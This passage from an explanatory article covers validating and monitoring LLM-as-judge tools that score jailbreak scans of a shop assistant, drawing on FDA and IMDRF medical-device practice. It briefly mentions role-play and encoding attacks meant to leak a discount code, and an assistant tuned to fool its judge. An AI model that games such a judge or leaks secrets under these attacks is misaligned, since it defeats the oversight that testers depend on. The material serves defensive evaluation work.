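Makers of medical software have to validate it for its stated intended use. IMDRF lists a mismatch between the validation setting and the setting of actual use as a distinct risk. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) go further in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, arguing that generic benchmarks "carry no weight in most safety critical contexts". They rely instead on evidence from the specific task.

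For the shop's judge, a statement of intended use might read: "This judge decides whether a reply reveals the shop's discount code. We have validated it on assistant version 4.2's English replies to role-play and encoding attacks. It misses many encoded replies. We have not validated it for other languages, other secrets or multi-turn conversations." Anyone who wants to reuse the judge to detect leaked customer addresses can see that nobody has validated it for that purpose.

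The intended use also determines how accurate the judge has to be. Under IMDRF's draft, the required accuracy depends on how serious the condition is, whether a later step can catch errors, and whether the result leads to action without human review. A judge can have many false alarms if a person reviews every reply it flags, but not if it automatically blocks a software release.

### A plan for changes

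In the US, makers of AI-enabled devices can get some updates approved in advance. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks for a plan with three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then introduce the covered changes without applying again each time. Some changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA first finalised the guidance in December 2024, adding a section on version control (RAPS, 2024), and issued the current version in August 2025.

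Other parts of the FDA's rules are less settled. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft from January 2025 that covers the whole life of AI-enabled device software. In October 2026, the FDA still had to finalise that draft, and it listed this among its top priorities for the next 12 months, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In August, it had asked the public how it should evaluate and monitor generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). A model-based judge is usually a generative model, so the rules for the most similar medical devices are not yet finished.

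The basic plan still carries over to scans. Suppose the shop's team wants to tell its judge to decode replies before grading them. Before making the change, the team sets aside a frozen set of labelled replies, which it won't use to write or improve the judge's instructions, and agrees on this plan:

| Trigger | Check | Limit | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| New judge version, instructions or cutoff | Run the judge on the frozen set | At most 2 misses in 124 successes and 2 false alarms in 320 failures | Keep the old judge |
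| Every scan, even without an announced change | The same | The same | Re-score the saved replies with a judge that passes |
| New assistant version, type of attack or language | Label a fresh sample of replies | Intervals narrow enough for the decision | Mark the rate "judge not validated on this target" |
| New success criterion | Relabel the frozen set and start again | None, since the rate now measures something else | |

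The impact assessment covers how the change will affect the shop's results. If the new instructions raise the judge's sensitivity from 78% to 97% and its specificity stays at 96%, the expected ASR rises from about 15% to 18% even though the assistant is no easier to attack. To keep the two scans comparable, the team can rescore the first scan's saved replies with the new judge.

### No misses in 100 known successes

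A simple acceptance test would require the judge to catch all of 100 known successful attacks. If its true miss rate is m and its errors are independent, it passes with probability (1 − m)^100, which is just under 5% at a miss rate of 3%. A pass therefore rules out miss rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but the judge could still miss up to about 30 of the next 1,000 successful attacks. Lowering the limit to 1% requires the judge to catch all of 299.

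The test is also hard on good judges. One that misses only 1% of successes would fail it 63% of the time. A larger set that allows a few misses is fairer:

| Known successes | Misses allowed | A judge that misses 1% passes | A judge that misses 5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 5% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 5% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 5% |
| 100 | 0 | 37% | 0.6% |

False alarms need a stricter limit when most attacks fail. A judge that raises no false alarms on 100 attacks known to have failed could still have a false-positive rate of 3%, and it would then report an ASR of 3% for a target that resisted every attack. The shop's plan therefore uses 320 failed attacks. If the judge raises two false alarms or fewer on them, its false-positive rate is below 2%, with 95% confidence.

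The composition of the frozen set matters as much as its size. The shop's first scan produced 123 labelled successes, but people found most of them by reading replies the judge had flagged. The judge had caught 112 of the 120 successes that had a verdict, or 93%, compared with an estimated 78% in the whole scan. A frozen set made from these labels would overstate the share of successes that the old judge, and any judge like it, can catch. The team should label more of the replies that the judge marked as failures, to add successes it missed, particularly encoded ones.

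IMDRF's principles for machine learning call for test data that are independent of the data used in development. Repeated testing reduces this independence. If a team tries ten versions of its instructions, each with a true miss rate of 5%, the chance that at least one passes the 124-success test is about 40%, assuming independent errors. IMDRF suggests tracking how often people use a dataset, since overuse can be a reason to retire it early.

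### When the provider changes the judge

The FDA's plans are designed for makers who decide when to change their devices. A tester who uses a hosted judge doesn't have that control, because the provider can update the model without changing its name. The judge that passed in March may not be the one scoring replies in April. IMDRF's draft lists changes in third-party, general-purpose models as a source of declining performance.

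Running the frozen set alongside every scan solves most of this. It adds 444 judge calls but no human work, because the labels already exist, and it provides evidence about the judge for each scan. A monthly check would take fewer judge calls but could leave a month of results in doubt. The tester should compare individual verdicts as well as count errors, since an updated judge might still miss two successes, but different ones. A model-based judge also varies from run to run, so it helps to run the unchanged judge several times first to see how many verdicts normally flip.

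If the updated judge fails, the remedy used for medical device software is to return to the previous version. That may be impossible if the judge is a hosted model and the provider has withdrawn that version. Testers can avoid this problem by running an open-weight judge on their own computers, as long as they also keep the compression level and the software that runs the model unchanged. Both affected how models responded to attacks in the experiment by Evertz and colleagues, and could presumably affect a judge's verdicts too.

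Hospitals can try out new software through silent testing, in which it runs in the background and clinicians don't see its output. A tester who plans to replace a judge can do the same by having the new judge score every reply for a few weeks while the old one still supplies the official rate. People then label a sample of the replies on which the judges disagree, and some on which they agree, in case both are wrong.

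### Scaling the checks to the risk

A developer who only wants a list of weaknesses to fix does not need to run all these checks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that ties the requirements to clinical risk. It first reviews 49 healthcare studies that used a model as a judge. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the other 36 involved a median of three. None of the 49 tested whether the judge's performance stayed stable over time.

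MedJUDGE has three tiers. The last column of the table suggests a comparable use of a scan:

| Tier | Healthcare example | Monitoring of the judge | Comparable scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (low risk) | Summarising research papers | Lock the version and log dates | Finding weaknesses, with a person reading every reported success |
| B (moderate) | Checking clinical notes that a person verifies | Recalibrate every quarter | Comparing two versions of a product before release |
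| C (high) | Triage or medication alerts | Monitor continuously, with fixed test cases | Approving a release automatically, or publishing a ranking |

The tiers are a sensible idea, but the framework's numerical limits are much harder to defend. Li, Akhtar and colleagues themselves call the limits starting points that need testing across clinical tasks, and they describe MedJUDGE as a conceptual framework, not a validated standard.

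One set of limits caps the error rate of a system of judges at 30%, 10% or 5%, depending on the tier. The 30% comes from a study in which physicians agreed with each other at a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each verdict) of up to 0.73, which the framework treats as 27% disagreement. But subtracting macro F1 from 1 doesn't give the rate of disagreement. The example judge from the earlier tables has a macro F1 of 0.60 when 5% of attacks succeed, yet it disagrees with the labels on 19.5% of responses, not 40%. An overall error limit is also too easy to meet in a scan. If 4% of attacks succeed, a judge that marks every attack as failed meets even the 5% limit for high-risk uses.

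Another proposed rule triggers a formal review when people override more than 15% of the judge's decisions. If people read only the flagged replies, the override rate is one minus the judge's precision, so it changes with the target even if the judge stays the same. For the example judge, it would be 18% or 81%, depending on the target.

The framework's fixed test cases, which it calls sentinels, carry over better because they don't depend on the target. They work like the shop's frozen set, with an alert if performance moves more than 5% from its baseline. The number of changed verdicts needed to trigger the alert depends on the number of cases. One is enough with ten cases, but it takes more than 50 with 1,000. A tester should therefore choose the limit and the number of cases together, as in the acceptance test.

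### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

**Attackers and developers adapt to a test, which diseases rarely do.** Medical software also needs monitoring for changes in its patients, but those patients aren't trying to fool it. If the shop's supplier tuned a new assistant to the judge, the frozen set would show nothing wrong, because it contains only the old assistant's replies, which the judge still handles well. A frozen set can therefore show that the judge hasn't changed, but only fresh labels can show that it is still accurate.

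Attacks have no fixed population. The maker of a lung cancer test can describe the intended patients and recruit a sample of them. A tester can draw a random sample from a library of attacks, but next month's attacks won't be in it. A general claim that a judge is "validated for jailbreaks" therefore refers to no defined population comparable to those patients. A statement of intended use is still valuable, as long as it names the library and its date.

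**The reference standard is less settled, though medicine has a similar problem.** Testers disagree about whether a vague or useless answer counts as success, and physicians disagree about language-model outputs too. In one of the studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues cite, agreement between clinicians was only 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly below the 0.47 for a panel of model-based judges. The medical practice of measuring agreement between experts before judging the software works equally well for scans. Clegg and colleagues also propose sending cases to a person when several model-based judges disagree, which catches some ambiguous replies but not the mistakes the judges share.

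**Scanners have no regulator.** Under an FDA change plan, the maker commits to limits in advance and in exchange can skip later applications. A scanner company that writes its own plan has no applications to skip, and if its new judge fails, it can loosen the limit without telling anyone. Publishing a dated plan before the change makes this easier to notice. A customer can also put the plan in the contract, with the right to run the judge on a private frozen set. Version control, independent test data and a stated intended use help the tester even if nobody else checks.
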